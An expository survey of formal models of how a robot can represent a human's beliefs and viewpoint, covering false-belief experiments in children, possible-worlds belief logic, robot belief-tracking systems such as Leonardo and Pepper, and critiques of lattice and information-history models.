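# Formal models of perspective-taking between an AI agent and a human

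## What a formal model of another's viewpoint has to represent

Perspective-taking is the ability to work out how a situation looks, or what seems true in it, from someone else's position. Developmental psychologists have tested it in children since the 1950s, and robotics and AI researchers want it for machines that work alongside people. People act on what they believe, so a machine that predicts their actions from its own information will mispredict anyone who has missed some of it. A formal model of perspective-taking is a mathematical structure (a diagram of alternatives, a function, a probability distribution) from which a program can compute what another party sees, knows or wrongly believes.

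The moved-cup story illustrates most of the difficulty. A human, H, puts a cup in the cupboard and leaves the kitchen. While H is away, a robot, R, moves the cup to the drawer. When H comes back for the cup, R should predict that H will look in the cupboard, even though R's own information is that the cup is in the drawer.

### The false-belief task

The story comes from child psychology, where Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original in 1983. In the version retold in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001), a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child who hears the story has to say where Maxi will look. Across two such stories, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the original place both times, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the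 6- to 9-year-olds, according to Wimmer and Perner's abstract (reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*). Forgetting explains little of this, because when 4- to 6-year-olds erred, they had forgotten the first location in only about 20% of cases.

Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies of false-belief tasks and found that children go from scoring below chance to scoring above it during the preschool years, across countries and variants of the task. In one well-known version, Maxi puts chocolate in one place, someone moves it while he is away, and children must say where he will look for it. A child who guesses between the two places is right half the time, but 3-year-olds mostly do worse because they name the place where the chocolate really is. A program that stores one set of facts and uses it to answer every question about Maxi will make the same error, because it has no separate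 record of what he believes.

The test works only if the belief is false. If Maxi had watched the move, a child could answer correctly from the real location without thinking about Maxi. Bloom and German (2000) explain this and list the task's other demands, which are close to a specification for a programmer. The child must follow two characters, see that one of them could not have observed the move, and remember both the old and new locations.

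Aaron Norby, a philosopher at Yale, and a co-author at Harvard object that the field has focused too much on false belief and neglected the more general ability to track another's understanding of the world and keep it separate from one's own. An agent needs this separation even when the other person is ignorant rather than mistaken. If R drops a spoon into a drawer that H has never thought about, H has no belief about the spoon, so R has to keep the spoon out of its record of what H believes.

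In the less-discussed second half of Wimmer and Perner's stories, the protagonist wants either to mislead a rival about the object's location or to help a friend find it. Children who had correctly predicted where he would search also said, 85% of the time, that he would send the rival to the new location and the friend to the old one. Because he doesn't know the object has moved, his attempt to mislead the rival sends the rival to it. A belief is an input, along with a goal, to the computation that produces an action, and a false belief can produce an action that defeats the goal.

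### What someone sees, and how it looks to them

In *Cognitive Development*, the psychologist John Flavell (1999) distinguishes two levels of perspective-taking. At Level 1, a child can infer that another person sees something the child does not, or the reverse. Young preschoolers already have a workable rule for this, which could be programmed almost as stated: a person sees an object if and only if their eyes are open and aimed roughly at it and nothing blocks the view. At Level 2, a child understands that the same thing may look different from two positions.

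*What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Flavell's 1981 experiments, which show the gap. Three-year-olds could tell whether an experimenter sitting opposite saw the dog or the cat on a two-sided card. They did much worse when asked whether a picture of a turtle looked upright or upside down to the experimenter.

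Later work divided Level 2 further. Moll, Meltzoff and colleagues (2012), in *Taking Versus Confronting Visual Perspectives in Preschool Children*, used a yellow filter that made a blue object look green to an adult on the far side of it. When the adult asked for "the green one", 3-year-olds chose the right object on 71% of trials. When they had to judge what colour each party saw in the same picture, they scored 44%, no better than chance. Children of four and a half scored 79% and 74% on the two tasks. Moll and colleagues conclude that 3-year-olds can take a perspective but cannot yet confront it with their own. They class the false-belief task as a confrontation, because the child must accept that one object can count as being in the drawer or in the cupboard depending on who is thinking of it. Formally, a function that outputs H's view is enough for taking a perspective, but confronting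 it requires a structure that holds both views at once and links them to the same object.

The mathematical models that follow need not resemble how children take another's perspective. Ding and colleagues asked 163 four-year-olds to pick the photograph that a photographer would take from a given position. The children did best when the photographer shared their viewpoint, next best when the photographer stood opposite, and worst when the photographer stood at a right angle. In a program, by contrast, a quarter turn and a half turn are the same kind of coordinate change.

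### Facts, states and change

A *predicate* is a symbol for a property or relation, such as In(cup, drawer), that is true or false in a given situation. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and the simplest way to write one is as the set of facts that hold, with everything unlisted false. Just after H shuts the cupboard door the state is

$$s_0=\{\text{In(cup, cupboard)},\ \text{At(H, kitchen)},\ \text{At(R, kitchen)}\}.$$

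*Quantifiers* make general statements about objects, agents or states. The symbol ∃ reads "there is" and ∀ reads "for every", so ∃x In(cup, x) means that the cup is in some place or other. A *transition function* T takes a state and an action and returns the next state. For R's action it deletes one fact and adds another:

$$T(s,\text{move})=(s\setminus\{\text{In(cup, cupboard)}\})\cup\{\text{In(cup, drawer)}\}.$$

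H's leaving deletes At(H, kitchen) and H's return puts it back. After all three actions the state is {In(cup, drawer), At(H, kitchen), At(R, kitchen)}.

If H instead stays and watches R move the cup, the final state contains the same three facts, but H goes to the drawer rather than the cupboard. A function of the final state alone would make the same prediction for both stories, so it would be wrong about one of them. A model of H's viewpoint therefore has to represent something besides the present physical facts, either a history of who witnessed what or H's beliefs.

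### Possible worlds

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka gave beliefs their standard mathematical form in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The idea is that believing something means ruling out the alternatives in which it is false. A *possible world* is a way things might be, as far as some agent can tell, and each world has a state attached to it. For each agent i, arrows run from a world to the worlds that i considers possible there. These arrows make up i's *accessibility relation*, written →ᵢ. Two worlds are enough for the moved cup at the moment of H's return:

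```
     R                           H, R
    (loop)                      (loop)
  +-----------------+         +-------------------+
  | w1 (actual)     |--- H -->| w2                |
  | cup in drawer   |         | cup in cupboard   |
  +-----------------+         +-------------------+
```

The *belief operator* $B_i\varphi$ reads "agent i believes φ". Writing $w\models\varphi$ for "φ is true at world w", its definition is

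$$w\models B_i\varphi\quad\text{exactly when}\quad v\models\varphi\ \text{ for every world } v \text{ with } w\to_i v.$$

The formula In(cup, drawer) ∧ $B_H$ In(cup, cupboard), where ∧ stands for "and", means that the cup is in the drawer and H believes it is in the cupboard. The left half is true at w1 because the state there contains that fact. The right half is true at w1 because H's only arrow out of w1 leads to w2, where the cup is in the cupboard. The whole formula is therefore true at w1.

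The formula remains true at w1 with $B_R$ in front of it, because R's only arrow out of w1 returns to w1, where the formula is true. R therefore believes that H is mistaken. This is a second-order belief. First-order beliefs are about the world, and a belief of order n is about someone's belief of order n − 1. H has second-order beliefs too. H's arrow from w1 leads to w2, where R's arrow loops back to w2, so $B_H B_R$ In(cup, cupboard) is true at w1. This means H believes that R also thinks the cup is where H left it.

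H can be wrong because H has no arrow from w1 back to w1. If every world has an i-arrow to itself, then whatever i believes is true, and logicians write $K_i\varphi$, "i knows φ". In the diagram, R's arrows satisfy this condition and H's do not. Belief usually requires only that every world has at least one i-arrow leading out. An agent with no arrows would believe everything, including contradictions, because a condition on every world the arrows reach is trivially met when they reach none. The definition also implies that H believes every logical consequence of H's beliefs, which no real person does.

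### The cup and the prize

Representing belief as an ordinary predicate, without possible worlds, fails once an object has two names. It does work for the moved cup as described, where the state can store ThinksIn(H, cup, cupboard) next to In(cup, drawer).

Suppose the cup is the prize in a party game, and R knows this but H does not. Ordinary logic allows the substitution of equals, so if a = b, whatever is true of a is true of b. From cup = prize and ThinksIn(H, cup, cupboard) it follows that ThinksIn(H, prize, cupboard). But H thinks the prize is a vase in the hall, so H does not go to the cupboard when asked to fetch the prize. The premises are true and the conclusion is false, so "thinks" cannot relate H, an object and a place in the way that "in" relates an object and a place.

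In a possible-worlds model, a description can pick out different objects in different worlds. At w1 "the prize" picks out the cup, and at w2 it picks out the vase. Then, at w1, cup = prize and $B_H$ In(cup, cupboard) are both true, but $B_H$ In(prize, cupboard) is false. Substituting one term for the other inside H's beliefs becomes safe once $B_H$(cup = prize) holds. Philosophers trace the problem to Gottlob Frege, who distinguished an object from its "mode of presentation", the way it is given to someone. Moll and colleagues use Frege's phrase to explain Level 2, which makes the upside-down turtle a visual analogue of the unrecognised prize.

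Children who pass the false-belief task can still fail to account for another person not knowing that an object is also something else. *Mental files and belief* (Perner, Huemer and Leahy, 2015) describes an experiment by Apperly and Robinson in which a puppet called Heinz sees a plain eraser and a die, and only the children know that the die is also an eraser. The children correctly say that Heinz doesn't know the die is an eraser. But when asked where he will look for an eraser, they choose at random between the two objects, as if he did know.

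One explanation is that the task overloads memory, and children's difficulty did disappear in a simpler version with a single object. Perner and colleagues think the difficulty comes from how children organize information. In their theory, a mature observer keeps a "regular" file on an object and a separate "vicarious" file for what someone else believes about it, with a restricted link between the two. Younger children open vicarious files that the other person has no grounds for, and fail to link them. The theory predicts an error that a study of 51 children found. A puppet learned that a ball was also a rattle, then watched "the rattle" go from box 1 to box 2. Children who passed the ordinary false-belief task said she would look for the ball in box 1, even though she knew it was the same object. The error disappeared at about the stage when children master second-order beliefs. Passing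 an ordinary false-belief task, such as the one with the moved cup, is therefore weak evidence that a system, human or artificial, can handle beliefs about identity.

### Some place or other

The order of symbols matters as well. Compare

$$\exists x\,B_H\,\text{In(cup},x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad B_H\,\exists x\,\text{In(cup},x).$$

The formula $\exists x\,B_H$ In(cup, x) means that there is a particular place where H believes the cup is, while $B_H\,\exists x$ In(cup, x) means only that H believes the cup is somewhere. Both are true in the original story, where H believes the cup is in the cupboard. Suppose instead that H comes back knowing that R has tidied up, but not where things went. H's arrows out of w1 then lead to both w1 and w2. The second formula is still true because the cup is somewhere in each of those worlds, but the first is false because no single place contains it in both.

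R needs to act differently in the two cases. If H believes the cup is in the cupboard, H will walk to it without asking, and R has to correct the mistake, perhaps unprompted. If H believes only that the cup is somewhere, H will open one door after another or ask, and R has to supply the missing fact. R cannot choose between these responses if its notation stores "H has a belief about the cup's location" as a single yes or no.

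### Five questions for any model

Formal models of perspective-taking differ mainly in their answers to five questions, each of which has a version in the kitchen.

1. Can the model hold a false belief? R needs the cup in the drawer and H's cup in the cupboard, with neither overwriting the other.

2. Can it nest beliefs, and how deeply? Jacq, Johal and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture for Mutual Modelling*, describe a robot that plays a struggling pupil so that a child can teach it handwriting. To seem convincingly bad at writing, it needs a model of itself as the child sees it. Robotics research had until then stopped at one level, by their account, and they themselves ruled out unlimited nesting, partly because high levels would be hard to process in real time.

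3. Can it express uncertainty about what H believes? Perhaps the door was ajar and H glimpsed the move. R's arrows can then lead to two worlds with the same physical facts and different arrows for H. That records R's doubt but not its size: a 1% chance that H was looking and a 99% chance produce the same diagram.

4. Can it follow change? H opens the cupboard and finds it empty. The old belief has to go and something has to replace it, and a fixed diagram contains no rule for either.

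5. Can it infer belief from behaviour? So far the reasoning has run forwards, from what H saw to what H believes to where H goes. A robot that rolls in late sees only H's hand on the cupboard door. H may think the cup is in there, or may know exactly where the cup is and want a plate. Adults, as Flavell describes them, take beliefs and desires to determine action jointly, so a single action is compatible with many pairs of the two, and possible worlds alone give R no way to rank them.

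## Keeping a separate record of what the human believes

The simplest way for R to represent H's viewpoint is to keep two descriptions of the kitchen. One is the true state $s$. The other is a record $b_H$, the set of facts that R takes H to believe. When someone performs an action $a$, R applies the transition function to the true state, and applies it to H's record only if H saw the action:

$$s'=T(s,a),\qquad b_H'=\begin{cases}T(b_H,a)&\text{if H saw }a\\ b_H&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

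In the moved-cup story, the two descriptions separate at the third event:

| Event | Did H see it? | Cup's place in $s$ | Cup's place in $b_H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| H puts the cup away | yes | cupboard | cupboard |
| H leaves | yes | cupboard | cupboard |
| R moves the cup | no | drawer | cupboard |
| H returns | yes | drawer | cupboard |

To predict where H will look, R reads the cup's location from $b_H$ and gets the cupboard. If H had stayed to watch, the third row would have a "yes" and both descriptions would end with the cup in the drawer. The two stories end in the same physical state but with different records of what H believes, so R can tell them apart.

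The rule is less reliable once H's record is wrong. Suppose H comes back, still believing that the cup is in the cupboard, and watches R take it out of the drawer and put it on the table. That action deletes In(cup, drawer) and adds In(cup, table). It does not delete In(cup, cupboard), so H's record now has the cup in two places. A programmer can fix this by making every move delete all earlier locations of the object. That fix doesn't help if H instead opens the cupboard and finds it empty. Opening the door doesn't move the cup, so $b_H$ still has the cup in the cupboard. R has to update the record from what H can see, as well as from the actions H has witnessed.

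R must also read the record differently from the state. R treats any fact not listed in $s$ as false. If it read $b_H$ the same way, it would conclude that H, who has never thought about the spoon in the drawer, believes there is no spoon there. A fact missing from $b_H$ must instead mean that H has no belief about it. Even then, a list of simple facts cannot express "the cup is in the cupboard or the drawer", which is what H believes after hearing that R has tidied up.

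### Robots with a second set of beliefs

Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, built a version of this model into Leonardo, a humanoid robot at the MIT Media Lab. Leonardo filters observations rather than actions. At each time step, its sensors produce a set of observations $O$, and its belief system groups them into objects, merges these with the objects it has already recorded, and discards stale entries. In one example, the sensors detect three buttons and two lights, and the system merges these five observations into three objects: a red button that is on, a green one that is off, and a blue one that is on.

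A second copy of the same software keeps the person's beliefs. Its input is

$$O'=\{P(o)\ :\ o\in O,\ V(o)=1\}.$$

Here $V(o)$ is 1 if the person can see the thing observed and 0 if not, and $P$ converts the thing's position from the robot's coordinates to the person's. Leonardo counts a thing as visible if it lies within a cone extending from the person in the direction they are facing and is not behind an obstruction the robot can detect. This is nearly the rule Flavell found in young preschoolers.

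Breazeal and colleagues illustrate the result with two snacks in two boxes. The person sees where the snacks are and leaves, and someone then swaps the snacks and closes the boxes. When the person returns, the second belief system, which records what the person believes, is updated to show that the boxes are closed, because the person can see them. It still has the snacks in their old places, because no observation of them has passed the filter since the swap.

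The second belief system has its own memory, so it can still store a location that the robot itself no longer believes is correct. A simpler design would keep one set of beliefs and tag each object with whether the person can see it. The robot would then know that the person can't see the snacks, but not where the person thinks they are, because only the true location would be stored.

The empty cupboard is still a problem. The filter passes on observations of objects that are present, so an empty cupboard produces no observation of a cup. The old belief stays in the record unless a function that discards stale entries removes it, and a designer has to write that function to handle such cases.

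Leonardo also uses its record of the person's beliefs to infer what they want. It stores its own skills as *schemas*, each of which links a precondition, an action and a goal. When a person acts, Leonardo looks for a schema of its own with a matching movement, fills in the details from the person's record, and follows the chain of schemas upwards to a likely goal. In the kitchen, H reaches for the cupboard, and R finds the cup there in $b_H$ and infers that H wants it. R then checks $s$ for the cup's real location and can open the drawer. If $b_H$ had both a cup and a plate in the cupboard, R would stop following the chain where it became ambiguous and conclude only that H wants something from the cupboard. The method infers a single goal and attaches no probabilities, which Breazeal and colleagues list as something to change for more complex settings. It also recognises only actions that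 the robot has schemas for.

In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander describe a similar system that Grégoire Milliez and colleagues published in 2014. It keeps a separate belief base for each agent and maintains a three-dimensional model of the scene over time, from which it can work out each agent's visual perspective. According to Dissing and Bolander, both systems solve first-order false-belief tasks like the one with the moved cup, but neither goes beyond first-order beliefs.

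### The cost of nesting

One record per person leaves out what each person thinks the others believe. Suppose a guest, G, moves the cup to the drawer while H is outside, watching through the window. R notices H watching, but G does not. (Dissing and Bolander use a similar scenario with two girls and a marble.) H and G both know that the cup is in the drawer, so $b_H$ and $b_G$ are both correct. But G expects H to go to the cupboard, and neither record can represent that. R needs a further record, $b_{GH}$, for what G thinks H believes. R should update $b_{GH}$ only when G sees an action and sees that H has seen it too.

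The number of such records grows quickly. Suppose there are $m$ agents, including R. At depth one, R needs a record for each of the other $m-1$. For each of those agents, R then needs a record of what that agent thinks everyone else believes, which is again $m-1$ records, because the agent's model of R counts too. A record of what H thinks H believes would be redundant as long as people know their own beliefs. Each further level multiplies the number by $m-1$, so at depth $n$ there are

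$$(m-1)^n$$

records. For R, H and G, the records are:

- Depth one: H, G.
- Depth two: HR, HG, GR, GH.
- Depth three: HRH, HRG, HGR, HGH, GRH, GRG, GHR, GHG.

That makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 records. With five agents, the total down to depth three is 4 + 16 + 64 = 84, and with ten it is 819. If R and H are alone, there is only one record at each depth, so the total depends more on the number of agents than on depth.

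Each record describes the whole kitchen, and after every action R has to judge whether to update each one. These judgements get harder with depth. R can estimate from H's position whether H saw the cup move, but for $b_{GH}$ it has to estimate whether G noticed that H saw it. Many of the 14 records will usually have the same contents, so a program could save memory by storing one copy and a list of differences, but the designer would still have to choose a maximum depth in advance. Dissing and Bolander point out that nested belief bases could in principle reach any fixed depth; their own robot uses possible worlds and has no such limit.

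### A lattice of observers and situations

*The Observer–Situation Lattice* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes replacing the separate records with one structure. Its motivating example is a smart building where a maintenance robot sees a wet floor, a remote supervisor sees only a summary alert, and a security operator with other cameras sees nothing wrong. The system labels every belief with an observer and a situation and orders the labels, instead of giving each observer a separate belief base.

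There are two orders to begin with. Observer $o_2$ is above observer $o_1$, written $o_1\preceq o_2$, if $o_2$ has at least the knowledge available to $o_1$. Situation $\sigma_2$ is above $\sigma_1$ if every fact that is true in $\sigma_1$ is also true in $\sigma_2$, so higher situations are more specific. A *context* is a pair of an observer and a situation, and one context is above another when it is at least as high in both respects:

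$$(o_1,\sigma_1)\preceq(o_2,\sigma_2)\iff o_1\preceq o_2\ \text{ and }\ \sigma_1\preceq\sigma_2.$$

Two contexts are *comparable* if one is above the other, and many pairs are not. Alqithami requires both orders to be finite complete lattices, which means any group of elements has a lowest element above all of them (their *join*) and a highest element below all of them (their *meet*). The combined order is then also a complete lattice.

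A belief record is a triple $\langle\varphi,e,w\rangle$ of a formula, a context and a weight between 0 and 1. The credibility of a formula in a context is the largest weight that anyone has given it there or anywhere below:

$$\text{cred}(\varphi,e)=\max_{\substack{\langle\varphi,d,w\rangle\in B\\ d\preceq e}} w,$$

where $B$ is the set of all records, and the value is 0 if no record qualifies. It follows that credibility can never fall as one moves up the lattice, because a higher context draws on all the records of the lower ones and possibly more.

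Two algorithms maintain the belief records. When a new record with credibility $w$ is added at context $e$, *Relativized Belief Propagation* visits each context at or above $e$ and raises the stored credibility to $w$ wherever it was lower. *Minimal Contradiction Decomposition* links every pair of records whose formulas contradict each other and whose contexts are comparable. Each linked cluster is a separate contradiction. Another procedure then resolves the clusters, for example by deleting the beliefs with lower credibility.

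The propagation step is fast. In the timings in Alqithami's appendix, one update took 8 microseconds on average in a lattice of 9 contexts and 56 microseconds in one of 1,980. A curve fitted to that range shows the time growing roughly as the cube root of the lattice's size. In the largest runs, update time grew faster than the lattice, rising from an average of 127 to 3,125 microseconds (a factor of about 25) as the number of contexts increased twentyfold from 5,000 to 100,000. This does not support Alqithami's report that update time grows more slowly than the lattice up to 100,000 contexts, though the overheads of the distributed implementation used in those runs may explain the faster growth.

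Comparisons with older methods are less clear. On a lattice of 24 contexts, the system took 6.87 milliseconds, compared with 67.72 for a planner that reasons about beliefs and 5.34 for a distributed truth maintenance system (a program that tracks which beliefs depend on which others). In the appendix, however, the distributed system is three times slower than the lattice.

### The moved cup in the lattice

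Alqithami tested the lattice on seven tasks from psychology, and it passed each in under a millisecond. Three were versions of the moved-object story: the basic one, one with a distractor and one with several objects. The others covered a second-order belief, a belief that changes over time, a photograph that no longer matches the scene, and an object that looks like something it isn't. For each task, the modeller chose the contexts and entered the belief records, and the two algorithms did the rest. The significance of these results depends on how much of the answer was already in those records.

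The moved cup is a good way to find out. R saw everything that H saw and the move as well, so it seems natural to place R above H. Take a single situation $\sigma$, after H's return, and enter both parties' beliefs with full weight:

$$\langle\text{In(cup, cupboard)},(H,\sigma),1\rangle,\qquad\langle\neg\text{In(cup, cupboard)},(R,\sigma),1\rangle.$$

The symbol ¬ means "not". Since $(H,\sigma)\preceq(R,\sigma)$, H's record counts towards R's credibilities, and

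$$\text{cred(In(cup, cupboard)},(R,\sigma))=1.$$

R now believes with full credibility both that the cup is in the cupboard and that it isn't. This happens whatever the weights are, because R must give H's false belief at least as much credibility as H does. The records contain beliefs, and false beliefs pass up the lattice just as true ones do. Passing information upwards would be harmless if the records contained only knowledge, which is true by definition.

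The contradiction algorithm detects the clash because the two contexts are comparable, but resolving it can make things worse. If the program deletes H's record, R no longer knows where H thinks the cup is, so it cannot predict that H will go to the cupboard. If the program deletes R's record, R is left with H's mistaken belief. With equal weights, the rule "delete the less credible belief" does not determine which record to remove. Placing H above R instead would make H inherit R's correct belief.

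The modeller can avoid the clash by making R and H incomparable, with neither above the other. Both records then survive, and the query about H correctly returns the cupboard, but only because the modeller entered that answer. The lattice does not derive the fact that H missed the move. Leonardo's visibility filter solves that part of the problem.

Using separate situations for before and after the move doesn't help much either. The move makes a fact false, so neither situation can be above the other under the definition. H's belief from before the move doesn't carry over, and at $(H,\text{after})$ the credibility of the cup being in the cupboard is 0 until someone enters a value by hand. The structure has no built-in assumption that people keep their earlier beliefs, which the filtered update provides in its second line, "otherwise $b_H$".

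A lattice can save work by storing a belief that two observers share only once, but the modeller has to go back to separate copies when one observer's belief changes. Suppose R and H both saw the cup go into the cupboard. The modeller could record that fact once, at the meet of R and H, and both would inherit it. When R later learns that the cup has moved, the new record contradicts the shared one, and deleting the shared one also removes the belief from H.

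Even if R and H are incomparable, their join is above both and inherits both beliefs, so it also contains a contradiction, with full credibility both for the cup being in the cupboard and for its not being there. The contradiction algorithm does not detect this, because it links records only when their own contexts are comparable. Alqithami proves that the algorithm finds every contradiction between comparable contexts, and treats those as the only contradictory beliefs that can occur together. The join is a counterexample to the claim that no others can. This does no harm if R never consults the join, but R would have to consult it to pool what everyone knows.

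Alqithami's appendix gives full proofs of the theorems but no rule for keeping false beliefs from passing upwards. It proves that adding a record can never lower any credibility, so a correction can take effect only through deletion. An experiment with parts of the system switched off doesn't show how well deletion works, because the test apparently contained nothing that needed deleting. Without the contradiction algorithm, the system still answered every query, kept the same 142 belief records and got the same consistency score, and ran in 5.06 milliseconds instead of 7.60.

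The appendix also leaves out how the second-order task was set up, although it lists the result as a pass with a confidence of 0.95. The paper's formulas are propositional and have no belief operator, so no ordinary formula can express "G thinks that H believes the cup is in the cupboard". One solution would be to add observers such as "H as G sees H". For three agents down to depth three, that means adding the same 14 viewpoints as before and deciding where each goes in the order. Alqithami argues that the lattice avoids the explosion that nesting usually brings, but readers can't check this without knowing how the task was encoded.

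### Recording what someone has had access to

H can also acquire beliefs by being told things. If a neighbour phones to say that R has put the cup in the drawer, H will go to the drawer. The filtered update misses this, because $T$ describes how actions change the kitchen and the phone call doesn't change it. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, start instead from a person's *information access history*, which covers what they have come across, in what order, from whom and how credible it was.

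They represent this as a graph. Its nodes are agents and states of affairs, including states that do not hold, and its arrows have types such as belief, trust or desire. Each agent also has an ordered list of everything they have been exposed to. A false belief is a belief arrow from a person to a state of affairs that does not hold. If the person has never encountered the matter, there is no arrow, and the belief is absent rather than false. In the kitchen, H has a false belief about the cup and no belief about the spoon.

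Their worked example is a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label. Sam can't see inside, so if she has only read the label, she believes the bag contains chocolate. In a second version, a friend she trusts has already told her that it contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label. An observer draws two candidate graphs of Sam's beliefs, one with a belief arrow to chocolate and one with an arrow to popcorn. The observer gives each a *fit score* between 0 and 1 for how well it accounts for Sam's history and behaviour. The popcorn graph scores higher because Sam trusts the friend, even though the label is the more recent evidence.

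The observer stops when its confidence is high enough or when it has tried as many candidates as its capacity allows. One formula that Gurney and Marsella suggest for confidence after $\ell$ candidates with fit scores $f_1,\dots,f_\ell$ is

$$C_\ell=1-\prod_{j=1}^{\ell}(1-f_j).$$

Two rival candidates with a fit of 0.6 each give a confidence of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which is higher than either warrants alone, even though they contradict each other. Gurney and Marsella accept this, and say the number measures whether the behaviour makes sense, not whether only the chosen candidate explains it. A robot deciding whether to correct someone would need the second kind of confidence. If the observer rejects every candidate, the arrows involved lose some credibility for future attempts and never fully regain it.

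The theory also limits nesting. An observer with capacity $S$ models all the other agents at depth one. At each deeper level $k$, it adds at most $\lfloor S\rho^k\rfloor$ viewpoints under each viewpoint one level up, where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 and the brackets mean rounding down. With $S=3$ and $\rho=0.8$, the limit is one new viewpoint under each at depths two and three. If R assumes that H and G have the same capacity as it does, it tracks at most 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 viewpoints instead of 14. However, R would get the window story wrong if $b_{GH}$ were among the eight it dropped.

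Gurney and Marsella's account is so far a specification. They wrote a program to show that their definitions are consistent with one another, but they leave open how to generate and score candidates, which is most of the work in building such a robot.

### Summarising the record

A robot that works with the same person for months accumulates a very long record. In *TOMA*, Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues (2025) suggest condensing it into what they call *abstractions*, such as trust or respect, and letting the robot base its decisions on those.

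Their example is an artificial doctor, A, that works on a diagnosis with a human doctor, D. An *abstraction rule* leads from ordinary beliefs to an abstraction. A knows that D is a doctor and that the two of them are collaborating on a medical case, and it believes the rule that these two facts together justify trust. With → for "implies", the derivation is

$$\begin{aligned}&K_A\,\text{Doctor}(D),\quad K_A\,\text{MedicalCollaboration}(A,D),\\&B_A\big(\text{Doctor}(D)\wedge\text{MedicalCollaboration}(A,D)\to\text{Trust}(A,D)\big)\\&\Rightarrow\ B_A\,\text{Trust}(A,D).\end{aligned}$$

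It uses two standard principles of the logic of belief: A believes whatever it knows, and A believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a rule it accepts. If the two doctors later disagree about the diagnosis, A can defer to D because it trusts D, without searching all its records of D's past decisions.

A can take D's perspective by applying the same method to D's view of A. D may have stricter standards than A. In the example, D trusts A only if D believes that A is a doctor, communicates well and has useful medical abilities. A therefore needs second-order beliefs about each of these, and if it concludes that D doesn't know about its abilities, it can demonstrate them. These illustrations are worked out on paper, using rules that the designers wrote.

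Erdogan and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy in return for speed, and they warn that abstractions can be unsuitable where precision matters. A does not revise its abstractions after every event, so it may miss small changes in trust. Precision matters in the example of the moved cup. If R had condensed $b_H$ into "H knows this kitchen well", it would see no reason to speak up as H walked to the cupboard.

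## A robot that tracks nested beliefs with possible worlds

The number of separate records grows because each one holds a single viewpoint. A possible-worlds diagram holds all the viewpoints at once. The two worlds drawn earlier for the moved cup determine what H believes, what H believes R believes, and so on to any depth. But that diagram describes a single moment and has no rule for getting to the next. *Dynamic epistemic logic* provides the rule by representing actions mathematically and defining an operation, written ⊗, that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, including the beliefs in it.

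Dissing and Bolander put a version of this logic on Pepper, a humanoid robot, in 2020. Pepper watches people move coloured cubes between three lidded boxes and maintains one diagram of who believes what. As far as Dissing and Bolander know, it was the first robot to pass a higher-order false-belief task.

### The language and the update rule

The simplest formulas, called *atoms*, are either facts, such as In(cup, drawer), or a new kind, Sees(i, j). Sees(i, j) means that agent i is watching agent j and so notices everything j does. Every agent sees itself. Belief operators apply to both kinds of atom, so $B_R\neg\text{Sees}(H,R)$ means that R believes H isn't watching R.

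An action has the form $i:X$, where i is the agent who acts and X lists the atoms that the action makes true (+) or false (−). R's move is

$$R:\ -\text{In(cup, cupboard)},\ +\text{In(cup, drawer)}.$$

H's departure is $H: -\text{Sees}(H,R),\,-\text{Sees}(R,H)$. Leaving a room, in this system, just means that you and the people in it stop seeing each other.

An agent *observes* the action if it sees i, or if X changes whom it sees. To apply the action, R makes two copies of every world. The old copy keeps its facts, and shows how things stand for anyone who missed the action. The new copy gets the changes in X. Arrows between old copies stay as they were. Wherever there was an arrow $w\to_j v$, the new copy of w gets an arrow for j as well:

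$$(w,\text{new})\to_j\begin{cases}(v,\text{new})&\text{if } j \text{ observes the action}\\(v,\text{old})&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

R then makes the new copy of the actual world the actual world and discards any world that can't be reached from it by a chain of arrows. The two cases are the same as in the filtered update of a single record, but here they apply to everyone's beliefs about everyone.

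### The moved cup, action by action

Pepper only watches, but R can be one of the agents in the logic. R starts from a single world where H and R see each other and both have loops.

| Event | Changes | Observers | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| H puts the cup away | +In(cup, cupboard) | H, R | one |
| H leaves | −Sees(H, R), −Sees(R, H) | H, R | one |
| R moves the cup | −In(cup, cupboard), +In(cup, drawer) | R | two |
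| H returns | +Sees(H, R), +Sees(R, H) | H, R | two |

The diagram splits at the third event. The old copy of the single world has the cup in the cupboard, and the new copy has it in the drawer. R observes the move, so R's arrow from the new copy loops back to it. H doesn't, so H's arrow leads to the old copy. When H returns, the two worlds briefly become four, but both agents observe the return, so every arrow from a new copy leads to a new copy and R can discard the other two. This leaves:

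```
     R                           H, R
    (loop)                      (loop)
  +-------------------+       +-------------------+
  | w1 (actual)       |       | w2                |
  | cup in drawer     |-- H ->| cup in cupboard   |
  | H, R see each     |       | H, R see each     |
  | other             |       | other             |
  +-------------------+       +-------------------+
```

This is the same diagram that was drawn by hand in the first section, but here it is computed from the story. To take H's perspective, R moves the "actual" mark along H's arrow to w2 and reads the facts there.

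### Who was watching

In the standard form of the logic, each action has a small diagram whose arrows show who notices what. In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander (2018) first formalised the false-belief task this way, with Anne moving a marble from a basket to a box after Sally leaves the room. In the diagram for Anne's action, Sally's arrow led to an event in which nothing happens, so she did not notice the move. The model correctly predicted that Sally would believe the marble was still in the basket. But it predicted the same when he removed the step in which she leaves, even though she was then there watching, because her inattention was built into Anne's action.

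His solution was to attach conditions to the action's arrows, so that Sally notices the move if she sees Anne and misses it otherwise. One move action with two events then covers both stories. Without the conditions, an equivalent action for n agents needs $2^{n-1}+1$ events, or 513 for ten agents.

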